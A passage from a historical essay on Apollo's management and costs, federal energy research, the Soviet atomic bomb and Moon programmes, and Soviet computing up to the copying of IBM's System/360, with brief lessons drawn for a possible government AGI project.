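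The objection was the risk, since in 1961 nobody had brought two spacecraft together in orbit. If the manoeuvre failed near Earth, the crew could come home, but astronauts who failed to meet their ship near the Moon would die.

John Houbolt, a rendezvous specialist at Langley, campaigned for the idea despite the scepticism of Gilruth's group. Alessi's *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?* describes the two-volume report that Houbolt's committee issued on 31 October 1961 and the letter he sent soon afterwards to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator. Houbolt bypassed his superiors to send it, at considerable risk to his career.

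Over the following months, Gilruth's group came to support lunar orbit rendezvous. The Marshall centre in Alabama, where Wernher von Braun's engineers were developing the Saturn rockets, still preferred Earth orbit rendezvous, which would have used more of their rockets and given them more work in orbit. In June 1962 von Braun accepted lunar orbit rendezvous. He said all the options were feasible, but this one offered the best chance of success within the decade, and that chance would fade quickly if NASA did not decide within weeks.

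According to *Chariots for Apollo*, Webb heard the recommendation on 28 June and agreed, but wanted his deputy, Hugh Dryden, to take part in the decision. Seamans and two colleagues visited Dryden in hospital that night. He had opposed lunar orbit rendezvous because of the risk, but he liked the unanimity within NASA and gave his approval.

Von Braun's reasoning is good evidence that the deadline mattered. If the aim had been pre-eminence in space, he could have made a strong case that assembling ships in Earth orbit would also be useful for a later station. The deadline made this advantage irrelevant. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, accepted the same goal and still opposed the choice for months, but the dispute had narrowed to estimates of time, weight and risk, which engineers could at least try to calculate.

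Having a single customer also helped. The lander could fly only in space, and each one made a single landing. Because NASA was the only buyer, the lander did not have to be cheap, durable or suitable for anything else.

### Testing the whole rocket at once

The Saturn V had three stages, which fired one after another. Marshall planned to test them in the traditional way, with one major change per flight. It would fly the first stage alone, then add the second, then the third, and finally the Apollo spacecraft. Testing the complete vehicle would therefore take four flights.

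George Mueller, who replaced Holmes in September 1963, thought there was no time for this. Two engineers he asked for a frank assessment told him the first landing attempt would probably come in late 1971. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told NASA's centres to fly all the stages live, together with the spacecraft, from the first launch. He had seen this "all-up" method used on the Minuteman missile, which his former employer had helped the Air Force develop.

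Von Braun recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that the idea startled engineers who had learned from hard experience to change one thing at a time. Mueller persuaded them anyway. Ernst Stuhlinger, a member of von Braun's team, said Mueller did so "not with a technical argument but with a psychological argument" (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

There was also a technical argument for all-up testing. Suppose each of the three stages has a 90% chance of working on its first flight. The chance that all three work on a single all-up flight is then 0.9³, or about 73%. If the first stage fails, the engineers lose two expensive upper stages, but they learn as much about the first stage as they would have by flying it alone. If it works, the same launch also tests the second stage. All-up testing therefore risks more hardware to save time, which makes sense when a project has plenty of money and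 a fixed deadline.

The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. By one estimate, the stepwise plan would have taken an extra year and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to a historical note to Mueller's memo, his decision saved at least several months. Bangor Daily News' *George Mueller, NASA engineer who helped enable moon landing, dies at 97* (2015) quotes a NASA history as saying that the landing could not have taken place as early as 1969 without Mueller's decision.

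On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA's engineers traced the faults and put a crew on the third Saturn V that December. Flying the complete rocket from the first launch worked for NASA partly because its engineers had already fired every stage on test stands. The Soviet Moon rocket was also flown this way, but without that preparation, and all four launches failed.

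### Control of design changes and the 1967 fire

Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V. North American also built the main spacecraft, and Grumman built the lander. A change that suited one contractor could make another's part too heavy or stop their parts from fitting together.

Until late 1963, the directors of NASA's centres took orders from several programme heads in Washington. On 1 November Mueller put the three centres responsible for human spaceflight, in Alabama, Texas and Florida, under his control. Each centre's Apollo office then adopted the same five divisions as the office in Washington (programme control, systems engineering, testing, operations, and reliability and quality), so everyone had a counterpart at headquarters.

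Mueller also brought in Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who had managed Minuteman, to direct Apollo. Phillips introduced a system called configuration management, in which NASA first fixed a written version of the design. Anyone who then wanted to change the design, including a contractor altering its own part, had to describe the change, estimate its effects on cost, schedule and neighbouring parts, and get a board's approval.

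This system did not prevent the worst accident of the programme. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad when fire broke out in their cabin and killed them. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of material that burned fiercely in it. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

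More than a year earlier, Phillips had complained to North American's president about delays and poor workmanship. So the managers knew about some of the problems, but neither central control nor a clear goal had made them stop and fix everything. The deadline gave people a reason to keep going, though how much it contributed is hard to establish.

After the fire, NASA and North American fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. George Low took over management of the spacecraft and chaired a new board that had to approve every change to it. By his account, the board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969 and approved 1,341 of the 1,697 changes it considered. Since it approved about four in five, it probably helped mainly by making people work out the consequences of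 a change beforehand.

The first crewed Apollo flight took place in October 1968, 21 months after the fire, and the landing still met the deadline with five months to spare. NASA could recover because the accident destroyed one spacecraft and left the rest of the programme intact. A government that set a similar deadline for AGI could not assume its accidents would be as contained.

### What Apollo cost

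Stine puts the cost of Apollo over fiscal years 1960 to 1973 at $19.4 billion in the prices of the time, or $97.9 billion in 2008 dollars. The largest items were the Saturn V rockets ($6.4 billion), the main spacecraft ($3.7 billion) and the landers ($2.2 billion).

Another NASA analysis gives $25.4 billion but does not explain the calculation. Stine thinks the two counts probably cover different activities. The lower count includes the first studies but leaves out the Skylab space station of 1973 and the 1975 joint flight with a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft, which both used Apollo hardware. Overheads may also account for some of the $6 billion difference, because Apollo used buildings, tracking stations and staff that a narrow count would exclude.

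Estimates of Apollo's peak share of GDP also differ. Apollo received $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, or 0.4% of GDP. The higher estimate of about 0.8% covers all NASA spending, which was $5.9 billion that year according to federal budget tables. Stine's total for NASA is $4.5 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, but this appears to be the agency's research and development budget alone.

### Four criteria and the energy programmes

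Stine compares the Manhattan Project, Apollo and federal energy research after 1973 on four criteria: funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal, and the customer for the technology.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research after 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (2008 dollars) | $22 billion over 5 years | $98 billion over 14 years | $118 billion over 35 years |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
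| Perceived threat | A German atomic bomb | Soviet dominance in space | Insecure and expensive oil |
| Goal | A working bomb | A landing and a safe return | Diverse sources, commercial viability and environmental protection |
| Customer | Government | Government | Mostly private buyers |

The energy programmes cost more than Apollo in total only because they lasted much longer. They averaged about $3 billion a year, less than half of Apollo's average.

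Energy research also differed from Apollo in that the threat behind it faded. In 1977 President Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge the country would face in its lifetime, apart from preventing war. But oil prices fell markedly by 1986, and support for the research fell with them. Mowery and colleagues think these swings in public funding did further damage because they also discouraged private investors from committing money to technologies that the government might soon abandon.

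The energy programmes had neither a single goal nor a government customer, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Separating them would require a project that had only one.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a checkable goal, as Apollo did, but its products had to compete with ordinary oil and gas. Congress created it in 1980 to support large plants that private companies considered too risky to build alone. The plants would make substitutes for oil and gas, mainly from coal and oil shale. Congress set targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992.

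When energy prices fell, the plants lost their commercial purpose. Stine also mentions environmental and administrative problems and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. The corporation closed in 1986, far short of its targets. Because its failure had several causes, it does not prove that the lack of a government customer was decisive, but it does show that a numerical target was not enough.

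### Technologies that many users must adopt

Writing about climate policy in 2010, Mowery and colleagues argue that the bomb and the Moon landing are poor models for any technology that many different users must adopt. Neither project had to persuade anyone to replace something that already worked. Buyers of energy equipment compare a new product of uncertain reliability with an old one that has been used for decades. Fossil fuels also look cheaper than they are, because their prices leave out the damage from emissions. So an energy research project could meet all its technical targets and still change very little.

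Mowery and colleagues want governments to support demand as well as research, by pricing carbon, buying early products and paying for demonstrations. They expect political resistance from industries that stand to lose, on a scale that the Manhattan Project and Apollo never faced. They are also doubtful about prizes, because a fair competition requires a precise target, and meeting it would only begin a long period of improvement.

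They also quote Wilson and colleagues, who warned in 2007, writing about the search for an HIV vaccine, that a centralised "mission mode" suits only work that is inherently large and has a relatively clear way forward. Otherwise, they thought, central decisions can suppress new approaches. Apollo fits this description fairly well. Michael taught himself the mechanics of spaceflight from a textbook published in 1914, and a Russian theorist had described the basis of lunar orbit rendezvous in 1916. The Manhattan Project did not fit the description in 1942, but Groves's parallel methods show that a central project can tolerate some uncertainty if its leaders know the main candidates and can afford them all.

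Mowery and colleagues want many organisations to fund and carry out energy research, with a central body to set broad priorities and evaluate progress. One of their examples is British medical research, where attempts to coordinate or merge the public funders mostly failed, which left the funders free to back different approaches. British agricultural research had fewer sources of money and did worse, although it also had weaker links with universities and industry.

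*Stimulating Innovation in Energy Technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes a compatible position, arguing that America's energy problems justify a programme as large as Apollo, but not one with the same form. A government can spend on that scale without putting all the work under one authority.

### Choosing cases by their success

Members of Congress have named energy bills after both successful projects, proposing a New Apollo Energy Act in 2007 and a New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence in 2008. The 2009 version of the second bill listed seven technical goals, ranging from affordable alternative vehicles to nuclear fusion, so it lacked the single goal of its namesake. The House rejected it by 256 votes to 172.

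This habit distorts the evidence. Someone deciding whether to start a concentrated project needs to know how often such projects succeed. If a country starts twenty and four succeed, but people remember only those four, the method appears to work every time when it actually works 20% of the time. Nobody has a complete list of such projects, so the actual rate can't be calculated.

Less famous programmes belong on that list. In 1964 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began a programme to develop an artificial heart. It relied on contracts for specified devices, whereas the institutes usually let scientists propose their own research. According to a 1991 review, the programme was still trying to produce devices for long-term use in patients. The "War on Cancer" of 1971 also made more use of contracts that specified results and timetables, and those who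 drafted the law debated whether to put it under a separate authority reporting to the White House. Doctors now treat many cancers much better, but cancer is still a leading cause of death.

Advocates of decentralisation can make the same mistake. Most of the alternatives that Mowery and colleagues recommend, such as American agriculture and medical research, are successes, though their account of British agriculture is a useful exception. It would be fairer to choose projects by features visible at the start, such as budget size and the number of organisations in charge, and then compare how they turned out.

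Despite this problem, Apollo is useful evidence. Its records show how a deadline and a clearly defined goal affected particular decisions, and these effects would have been real even if the landing had failed. But the records cannot show how likely another project with the same features is to succeed.

### After the landing

Apollo's funding peaked three years before the first landing and then fell quickly. NASA stopped further production of the Saturn V in 1968, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. The programme left behind scientific results, skilled engineers and some demand for early integrated circuits. It did not leave a lasting way to reach the Moon, and Kennedy's goal had not required one.

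Later governments also set dates. In 2004 President George W. Bush announced a return to the Moon by 2020, and in 2019 Vice President Mike Pence called for a landing by 2024. NASA missed both dates. These goals were as checkable as Apollo's, so a checkable goal cannot explain Apollo's speed by itself. Apollo also had a much larger share of the federal budget and a rival that seemed to be ahead.

The current programme, Artemis, sent a crew around the Moon in April 2026. NASA (2026) plans for the Artemis III astronauts to practise docking with test versions of two landers in Earth orbit in 2027. It plans to attempt a Moon landing with Artemis IV in 2028. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts doubt the 2028 date and that China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030.

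In 1962, NASA chose one way of landing and one company to build the lander. For Artemis, it is paying both SpaceX and Blue Origin for very different designs. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will not choose between them until tests show which is better. NASA is also considering two upper stages for its own rocket. The value of keeping more than one option was clear in May 2026, when a Blue Origin New Glenn rocket exploded during a ground test. According to KSL's *The most complicated launch campaign ever* (2026), the explosion destroyed the company's launch site in Florida and delayed the first flight of a smaller version of its lander.

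NASA's aims have also widened to include a permanent human presence on the Moon and, eventually, a mission to Mars. In an interview reported in Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026), NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said it did not matter to him at the moment whether the landers were ready. He cared more about launching large rockets at least once a year. This may be a sensible way to avoid another half-century gap, but it gives NASA's engineers a less definite test for settling disputes than Kennedy's deadline did.

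## The Soviet bomb and the Soviet Moon programme

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after it began a full-scale effort to build one, but its Moon programme never landed anyone there. The state owned the laboratories and factories in both projects, so state ownership cannot explain the different outcomes. The projects differed in how far one authority controlled the work, and in whether the people who paid for it wanted the result.

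### Beria's committee

Soviet physicists were close behind their Western colleagues before the war. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a uranium bomb would need about ten kilograms of material, the same figure the British MAUD committee reached that summer. The German invasion in June stopped most of their work. A spy sent the MAUD report to Moscow in October, but nobody acted on it. The historian David Holloway gives two reasons in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018): the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and soon put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. Holloway estimates that about a thousand people, or fewer, worked on it in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for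 only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

Two weeks after Hiroshima, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed an order that put the work under a Special Committee. Beria was its chairman, and Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were the only physicists among its nine members. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), a translation of the order, shows how far the committee could override ordinary plans:

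- It had its own staff and its own account at the State Bank.
- It decided how much money, labour and material the project needed, and Gosplan, the state planning agency, had to write those amounts into the national plan.
- A deputy chairman of Gosplan gave up his other duties to run a department that served the committee.
- Within ten days it was to recommend which institutes and factories the project should take over.
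- Other organisations could not interfere with the project, or even ask about it, without special permission from the wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired.

So the planners provided what the committee asked for without weighing the bomb against the country's other needs, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like," according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book of that name.

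Kurchatov directed the science for the whole project, including reactors and uranium enrichment. Khariton ran the weapons laboratory from 1946. Like Groves, they pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium, because speed mattered more than cost. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project by 1951, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. Labour camps supplied many of the manual workers.

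Beria, a policeman, knew no physics and did not trust the physicists. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was working. After the 1949 test, he drove up to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether the explosion had looked the same. He could supervise the project this way because its goal was narrow, and he could tell whether a bomb had gone off. He would have had far more trouble judging whether a computer industry was improving fast enough.

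### What espionage saved

The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. He told the Soviets about the spontaneous fission that had made the plutonium gun unworkable, and he described the implosion bomb and gave its main dimensions. Soviet scientists had no plutonium samples in which to discover the fission problem themselves, but because Fuchs had told them about it, they avoided the crisis that had forced Oppenheimer to reorganise his laboratory. According to OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy, less detailed reports from Theodore Hall, a second physicist at Los Alamos, confirmed what Fuchs had supplied. This confirmation was especially useful because Beria was so suspicious.

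Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and they did the work and checked the results themselves. His suggestions earned him a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

Besides a design, the Soviet project needed uranium, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough. Khariton and a colleague had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year on the experimental reactor. The main supply came from deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, but the size of those deposits became clear only in 1946. Engineers then had to build reactors to make plutonium and a plant to extract it. They shut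 down the first production reactor for a year because of faults, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov's original target for a bomb was 1947, and he missed it by two years even with the American design.

Estimates of the time gained vary:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Holloway | All intelligence | Two or three years (a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without it) |
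| Federation of American Scientists | The Western scientists who passed on secrets | About two years |
| History Today | Fuchs alone | Six months to two years |

The Federation of American Scientists attributes the figure in the second row to "some estimates", and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports the third, which is a single recent estimate. Nobody can check any of these figures, because they all depend on how Soviet physicists would have managed without help.

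The delays in making plutonium are a reason to prefer the lower figures for the bomb design itself. If the physicists had to wait until 1949 for plutonium anyway, they could have spent part of that time working out their own design. But spies also supplied information on reactors and isotope separation, which probably shortened the wait.

The participants had reputations at stake. In the 1990s some former intelligence officers claimed most of the credit for the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected that claim on behalf of the physicists in *The Khariton version* (1993). Holloway gives weight to both the intelligence and the physicists' work, since only good physicists could have used the intelligence so well. He points out that the physicists later developed a hydrogen bomb independently.

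### How long the American monopoly lasted

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later. The Soviet Union's later start accounts for 35 months of that gap, and its longer project for the other 14. The American project took 34 months from Groves's appointment in September 1942, and the Soviet project took 48 months from the creation of Beria's committee in August 1945.

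Soviet scientists had an advantage in this comparison because they already had a research project and a stolen design at the start of the period being compared, but they were also working in a ruined country with almost no uranium.

Holloway estimates that perfect secrecy about the design would have extended the American lead from four years to six or seven. But secrecy could not have hidden the most important fact, that the bomb worked. Spies' reports had not persuaded the Soviet leaders to fund a large, concentrated project of their own, but Hiroshima did so within two weeks.

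Groves also tried to control the supply of uranium and thorium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States had about 90% of the world's supplies. His effort slowed the Soviet project at first, but uranium turned out to be much more common than he thought, and Soviet prospectors found it once they had the money and people to look.

American intelligence did not expect the monopoly to last long. According to History Today, the CIA estimated in 1946 that the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first Soviet test came only slightly before that period.

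### Why the monopoly did not bring lasting dominance

Carnegie Quarterly gives Holloway's figures for the American stockpile as nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union. Stalin knew from Fuchs that the stockpile was small.

American leaders also had no clear plan for using the bomb to win concessions. They were bringing their army home, and the public was tired of war. Stalin still expected them to try to use the bomb as leverage, so he took a hard line in negotiations to show that they could not frighten him. In mid-1948, while only the United States had atomic weapons, he blockaded the western half of Berlin. The monopoly may have discouraged him from going further, but this is hard to test, because Holloway thinks he wanted to avoid a war then anyway.

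Some people thought the West could have done much more with its lead. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless Stalin accepted international control of atomic energy. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies passed on secrets because they feared such a war and wanted a balance of power to prevent it. But Western governments were not inclined to attack, or even to take large risks to expand their influence.

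The growth of the stockpile gives Russell's view some support. The number of bombs more than quadrupled in 1948, so the monopoly was becoming more useful just before it ended. If the monopoly had lasted until 1951 or 1952, an American government would have had a far more credible threat. That government would still have had to be willing to kill a great many people, and then to occupy or inspect an enormous country to stop it from trying again.

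The slow growth of the stockpile is one reason for caution in applying this history to AGI. Each bomb needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI model immediately and is limited mainly by the number of computers available to run the copies. An AGI project with a four-year lead might therefore be able to use that lead sooner than the United States could use its nuclear lead, but its government would still have to decide whether it was prepared to coerce others.

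### A Moon programme with several chief designers

The Soviet space programme had no equivalent of NASA. State organisations called design bureaus, each led by a powerful chief designer, developed the rockets and spacecraft. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched the first satellite (Sputnik) and the first person in space. By the early 1960s Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel, who ran other bureaus, were competing with him for missile and space contracts.

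The Military-Industrial Commission, a government body, was supposed to coordinate the designers. In *Fighting Each Other*, a history of the Soviet Moon rocket, Siddiqi (2014) finds that the commission often approved several proposals for the same purpose. Its officials knew little about space technology and were afraid of offending the politicians who backed each designer. Chelomei, for example, employed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son.

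The Soviet government approved a giant rocket, the N1, in June 1960, before anyone had decided what it was for. Korolev suggested space stations, flights to Mars and various weapons. He made landing on the Moon a priority only in 1963. Air & Space's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* reports that Soviet managers became alarmed in May 1964, when NASA put a test version of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit. Khrushchev approved a Moon landing on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) gives the details of the decree, which set the landing for 1967 or 1968.

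The decree gave the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Chelomei, who would use his own spacecraft and his own rocket. Its budget for 1965 to 1970 divided the lunar money as follows:

| Project | Bureau | Budget (million rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed landing, including the N1 | Korolev | 700 |
| Robotic landers | Korolev | 130 |
| Crewed flight around the Moon and a robotic orbiter, including their rocket | Chelomei | 400 |

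Chelomei's share was about a third. NASA used the Saturn V and the main Apollo spacecraft for its first crewed flight around the Moon, in December 1968, so it did not need a second crewed programme. Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, and a year later Korolev took over the Soviet flight around the Moon with a spacecraft of his own. The spacecraft flew twelve times between 1967 and 1970, but the Soviets never thought it safe enough to carry a crew.

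### Glushko's refusal

Korolev also needed engines, but he and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of large rocket engines, disagreed about what the N1 should burn. Korolev wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene, which give more thrust per kilogram burned. Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and a form of hydrazine, which are toxic but stay liquid at ordinary temperatures. The armed forces preferred these because a missile fuelled with them could stand ready to launch. If the N1 had used them too, Glushko could have sold the armed forces much the same engine for their missiles.

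In July 1962 a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, considered the dispute for two weeks and voted unanimously for Korolev's choice. Glushko refused to build the engines. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house but failed to reconcile them. Korolev gave the work to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

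That same summer, von Braun's centre accepted NASA's decision not to use the route to the Moon that the centre preferred, and went on building the Saturn V. Von Braun worked for NASA and his centre depended on it for money, whereas Glushko had plenty of military contracts and could afford to leave.

He also kept trying to replace the N1. In the mid-1960s he and Chelomei proposed a rival Moon rocket, and the government funded work on it even though more than 500 organisations were already working on the N1. The government did not drop the idea until 1968.

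### The N1's failures

Korolev's engineers raised the number of engines in the N1's first stage from 24 to 30 so that a single launch could land a crew on the Moon. If each engine had a 99% chance of working properly, the chance that all 30 would do so was 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, compared with about 95% for the five engines in the Saturn V's first stage. The N1 could keep flying after losing some engines, but an engine that exploded could damage its neighbours, and 30 engines firing together might shake the rocket or disturb its fuel supply in ways that tests of one engine would not reveal.

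Unlike NASA, the Soviets decided not to build a test stand large enough for the complete first stage, so all its engines fired together for the first time at launch. Kuznetsov also had trouble getting time on the existing single-engine stands, because Glushko's missile engines occupied most of them.

All four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. Kuznetsov's engineers later produced an improved engine that passed its tests. An American company used stored engines of this type on its Antares rocket from 2013 until October 2014, when an engine failure destroyed one of the rockets. Kuznetsov's design could therefore fly, but it may never have been reliable enough for a rocket with 30 engines.

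### Was the Moon project less concentrated?

Beria's committee, which ran the Soviet bomb project, could take over any institute it needed, but even the head of the Soviet government could not get Glushko to build an engine for the N1 Moon rocket. In Apollo, Mueller had authority over all three NASA centres concerned. Command was therefore less concentrated in the planned economy's Moon project than in the market economy's. Siddiqi regards the Soviet bomb as the exception among the country's large scientific projects, and the N1, with its feuds and overlapping contracts, as more typical.

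Planning does not automatically concentrate effort, because a state can own every organisation involved and still leave them to fight over money. This also complicates the pessimist's argument from Soviet computing, since uncontrolled rivalry between state bodies may explain some of what looks like the result of central direction.

The Moon programme was also a poor test of decentralised competition. Designers could lose contracts to one another, but political patrons often decided who won, and a project could survive for years after a technical commission rejected its approach. The state was also paying for several Moon landing programmes when it could barely afford one. Siddiqi mentions that rival bureaus also competed to design Soviet aircraft and missiles. Competition was probably more useful there, because the armed forces wanted the product and could compare the designs.

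A project's outcome depends as much on whether its customer wants the result as on who is in command. Stalin badly wanted a bomb, but the Soviet armed forces, the main customers for rockets, saw no use for a Moon landing. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, told an official who asked for help, "I won't give you money." The Moon project lacked both a strong central authority and an eager customer, so comparing it with the bomb has the same weakness as Stine's energy case. The bomb-makers also had an American design to copy, while Korolev's engineers had to work out their own lander and rocket. And the bomb-makers worked under Stalin, when they could have been killed for failing.

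### Money, timing and Korolev's death

The Encyclopedia Astronautica, an enthusiast's website, attributes the failure of the Soviet Moon programme to a late start, too little money and feuds between designers. These explanations overlap, but the dates and budgets help to separate them.

The late start is enough to explain why the Soviets lost the race. They had less than five years between Khrushchev's decision and the Apollo landing, while NASA had eight years from Kennedy's speech. If they had taken as long as NASA, they would have landed in October 1972, but by the end of that year the N1 had failed four times and had never reached orbit.

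The Soviet landing programme was short of money. Siddiqi reports that it had cost 2.4 billion rubles by January 1973, which he converts very roughly to $7.2 billion in 1966 dollars. In 1989 a Soviet newspaper gave a total of 4.5 billion rubles, or $13.5 billion at the same rate. Apollo cost $19.4 billion. With more money, the programme might have built the missing test stand. But the shortage was partly a result of the divided command, because the Soviets spent some of their money on Chelomei's spacecraft and the rival rocket. It was also a result of weak demand for a landing, which better organisation would not have changed.

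Korolev died in January 1966, three years before the N1 first flew, and his deputy, Vasily Mishin, took over. Korolev might have defended the programme better, since he had had direct access to Khrushchev and had won back the flight around the Moon. But Glushko's refusal, the choice of Kuznetsov and the division of work with Chelomei all happened while Korolev was alive. Even before he died, the programme was weaker than one with formal authority over its suppliers, because it depended so much on his influence.

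RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* describes how the government replaced Mishin with Glushko in May 1974 and in effect ended the Moon programme. Glushko then proposed a new family of giant rockets that would burn liquid oxygen and kerosene, the combination he had refused to use for Korolev. One of them, the Energiya, flew successfully twice in the late 1980s.

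## Soviet computing from its first machines to copies of IBM

Soviet computing never had one definite task, like the one at which the Soviet Moon programme failed. Analysts have therefore usually judged it by the number of years between an American machine and the first Soviet one that could do the same work, a gap that was small at first.

### Lebedev's machines

Sergei Lebedev, an electrical engineer in Kiev, had the first Soviet computer running by the end of 1950. His MESM ("small electronic calculating machine") contained about 6,000 valves and performed about fifty operations a second. Lebedev then moved to Moscow and finished the larger BESM, which passed its official tests in 1953. After his engineers gave it a better memory, it performed about 8,000 operations a second and was among the fastest computers in Europe.

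His BESM-6 followed in 1968. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history of Soviet computing, it was ten times as fast as any earlier Soviet machine. The world's fastest computers, made by the American firm Control Data, were only a little over twice as fast as the BESM-6. But the BESM-6 still used separate transistors when Western makers were changing to integrated circuits, which combine many transistors on one chip. Soviet factories built only about 350 BESM-6s in twenty years.

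American observers thought highly of Soviet designers. *Scientific American* wrote in 1970 that they were as clever as any in the world but that the country lagged in production quality. RAND reported the same year that Soviet designers had developed circuits far more advanced than any yet seen in a Soviet computer.

### Many machines and little software

Besides Lebedev's machines, Soviet factories made several other families of computers, including the Ural, the Minsk and the Nairi. Each family had its own instructions, so a program written for a Minsk would not run on a Ural. Customers also altered their machines, so even two computers of the same model might be unable to share programs.

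This mattered because Soviet customers had to write much of their own software. American makers supplied programs with their machines, and one customer's programs were often useful to others. A CIA memorandum describes Soviet computers standing idle for months because their owners had nobody to program them.

Most Soviet computers were also designed for scientists, who enter a few numbers and want a long calculation. Factories and ministries instead need short calculations on large files of names and addresses. That requires a large memory, magnetic disks and reliable printers, and peripherals such as disks and printers were the weakest part of Soviet systems.

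The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) describes the Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet machine for this kind of work. It performed about 25,000 operations a second and ran for an average of 20 hours before something failed. The report compares it with American computers that performed several million operations a second and ran for several hundred hours between failures. The speed comparison is unfair because it sets an everyday Soviet machine against fast American ones. The same report rates one of IBM's smaller models, the 360/30, as about equal in speed to the Minsk-32. The choice of machines does not explain the difference in reliability as easily.

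The Soviet Union also had far fewer computers. A count in January 1970 found 5,500 there, 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States. That was 23 computers per million people in the Soviet Union (population about 242 million) and 308 per million in the United States (about 203 million). By 1973 the CIA put the totals at about 8,500 Soviet computers and more than 100,000 American ones. The ratio had barely changed, so the Soviet stock was growing about as fast as the American one.

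### The decision to follow IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a range of mainframes (large general-purpose computers) that could all run the same programs if they had enough memory. Late in 1967 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told American businessmen that his country would build its own modern range. The final choice of IBM's design apparently came in 1969, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). By then the Soviet Union had persuaded Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland to join what became the Unified System, or Ryad.

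The planners had good reasons to copy IBM. IBM and its customers had written a large library of programs that the Soviet bloc could hope to use at once. A single standard would end the confusion caused by incompatible machines. The design was proven, and several Western companies had used it in successful computers, so the planners expected to save development costs and reach mass production sooner. They could also fill gaps by importing IBM machines or compatible disk drives and printers.

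Some Soviet specialists strongly opposed the decision. The CIA mentions only that they found copying degrading, but later Russian accounts describe practical objections too. Lebedev pointed out that System/360 was already an old design and would be older still when the copies appeared. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural machines, wanted to work with the British company ICL. ICL's computers also followed IBM's design, and the company was willing to share its knowledge openly.

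The East Europeans also objected, because they already had computer programmes suited to their needs, and four of the five countries held licences for Western-style machines that were incompatible with Ryad. Poland in particular preferred its Odra computers, which it built under a British licence. Poland was supposed to become a major producer of one Ryad model, but by 1975 it had made only one prototype.

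The schedule gives some support to Lebedev's objection. IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in 1965, and the Soviet planners wanted Ryad in series production by 1970, so they accepted a lag of five years even if nothing went wrong. Series production began in late 1972, with two of the smaller models. But continuing with Soviet designs would also have brought delays, and nobody can say whether those would have been shorter.

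### What copying involved

A computer's instruction set is the list of basic operations its processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or moving one to memory. Every program is translated into these instructions before it runs. If a Ryad processor carried out IBM's instructions with the same results, it could in principle run IBM's programs, even if its circuits were different. Soviet engineers adopted the instruction set and overall organisation of System/360, but they had to redesign nearly everything below that level.

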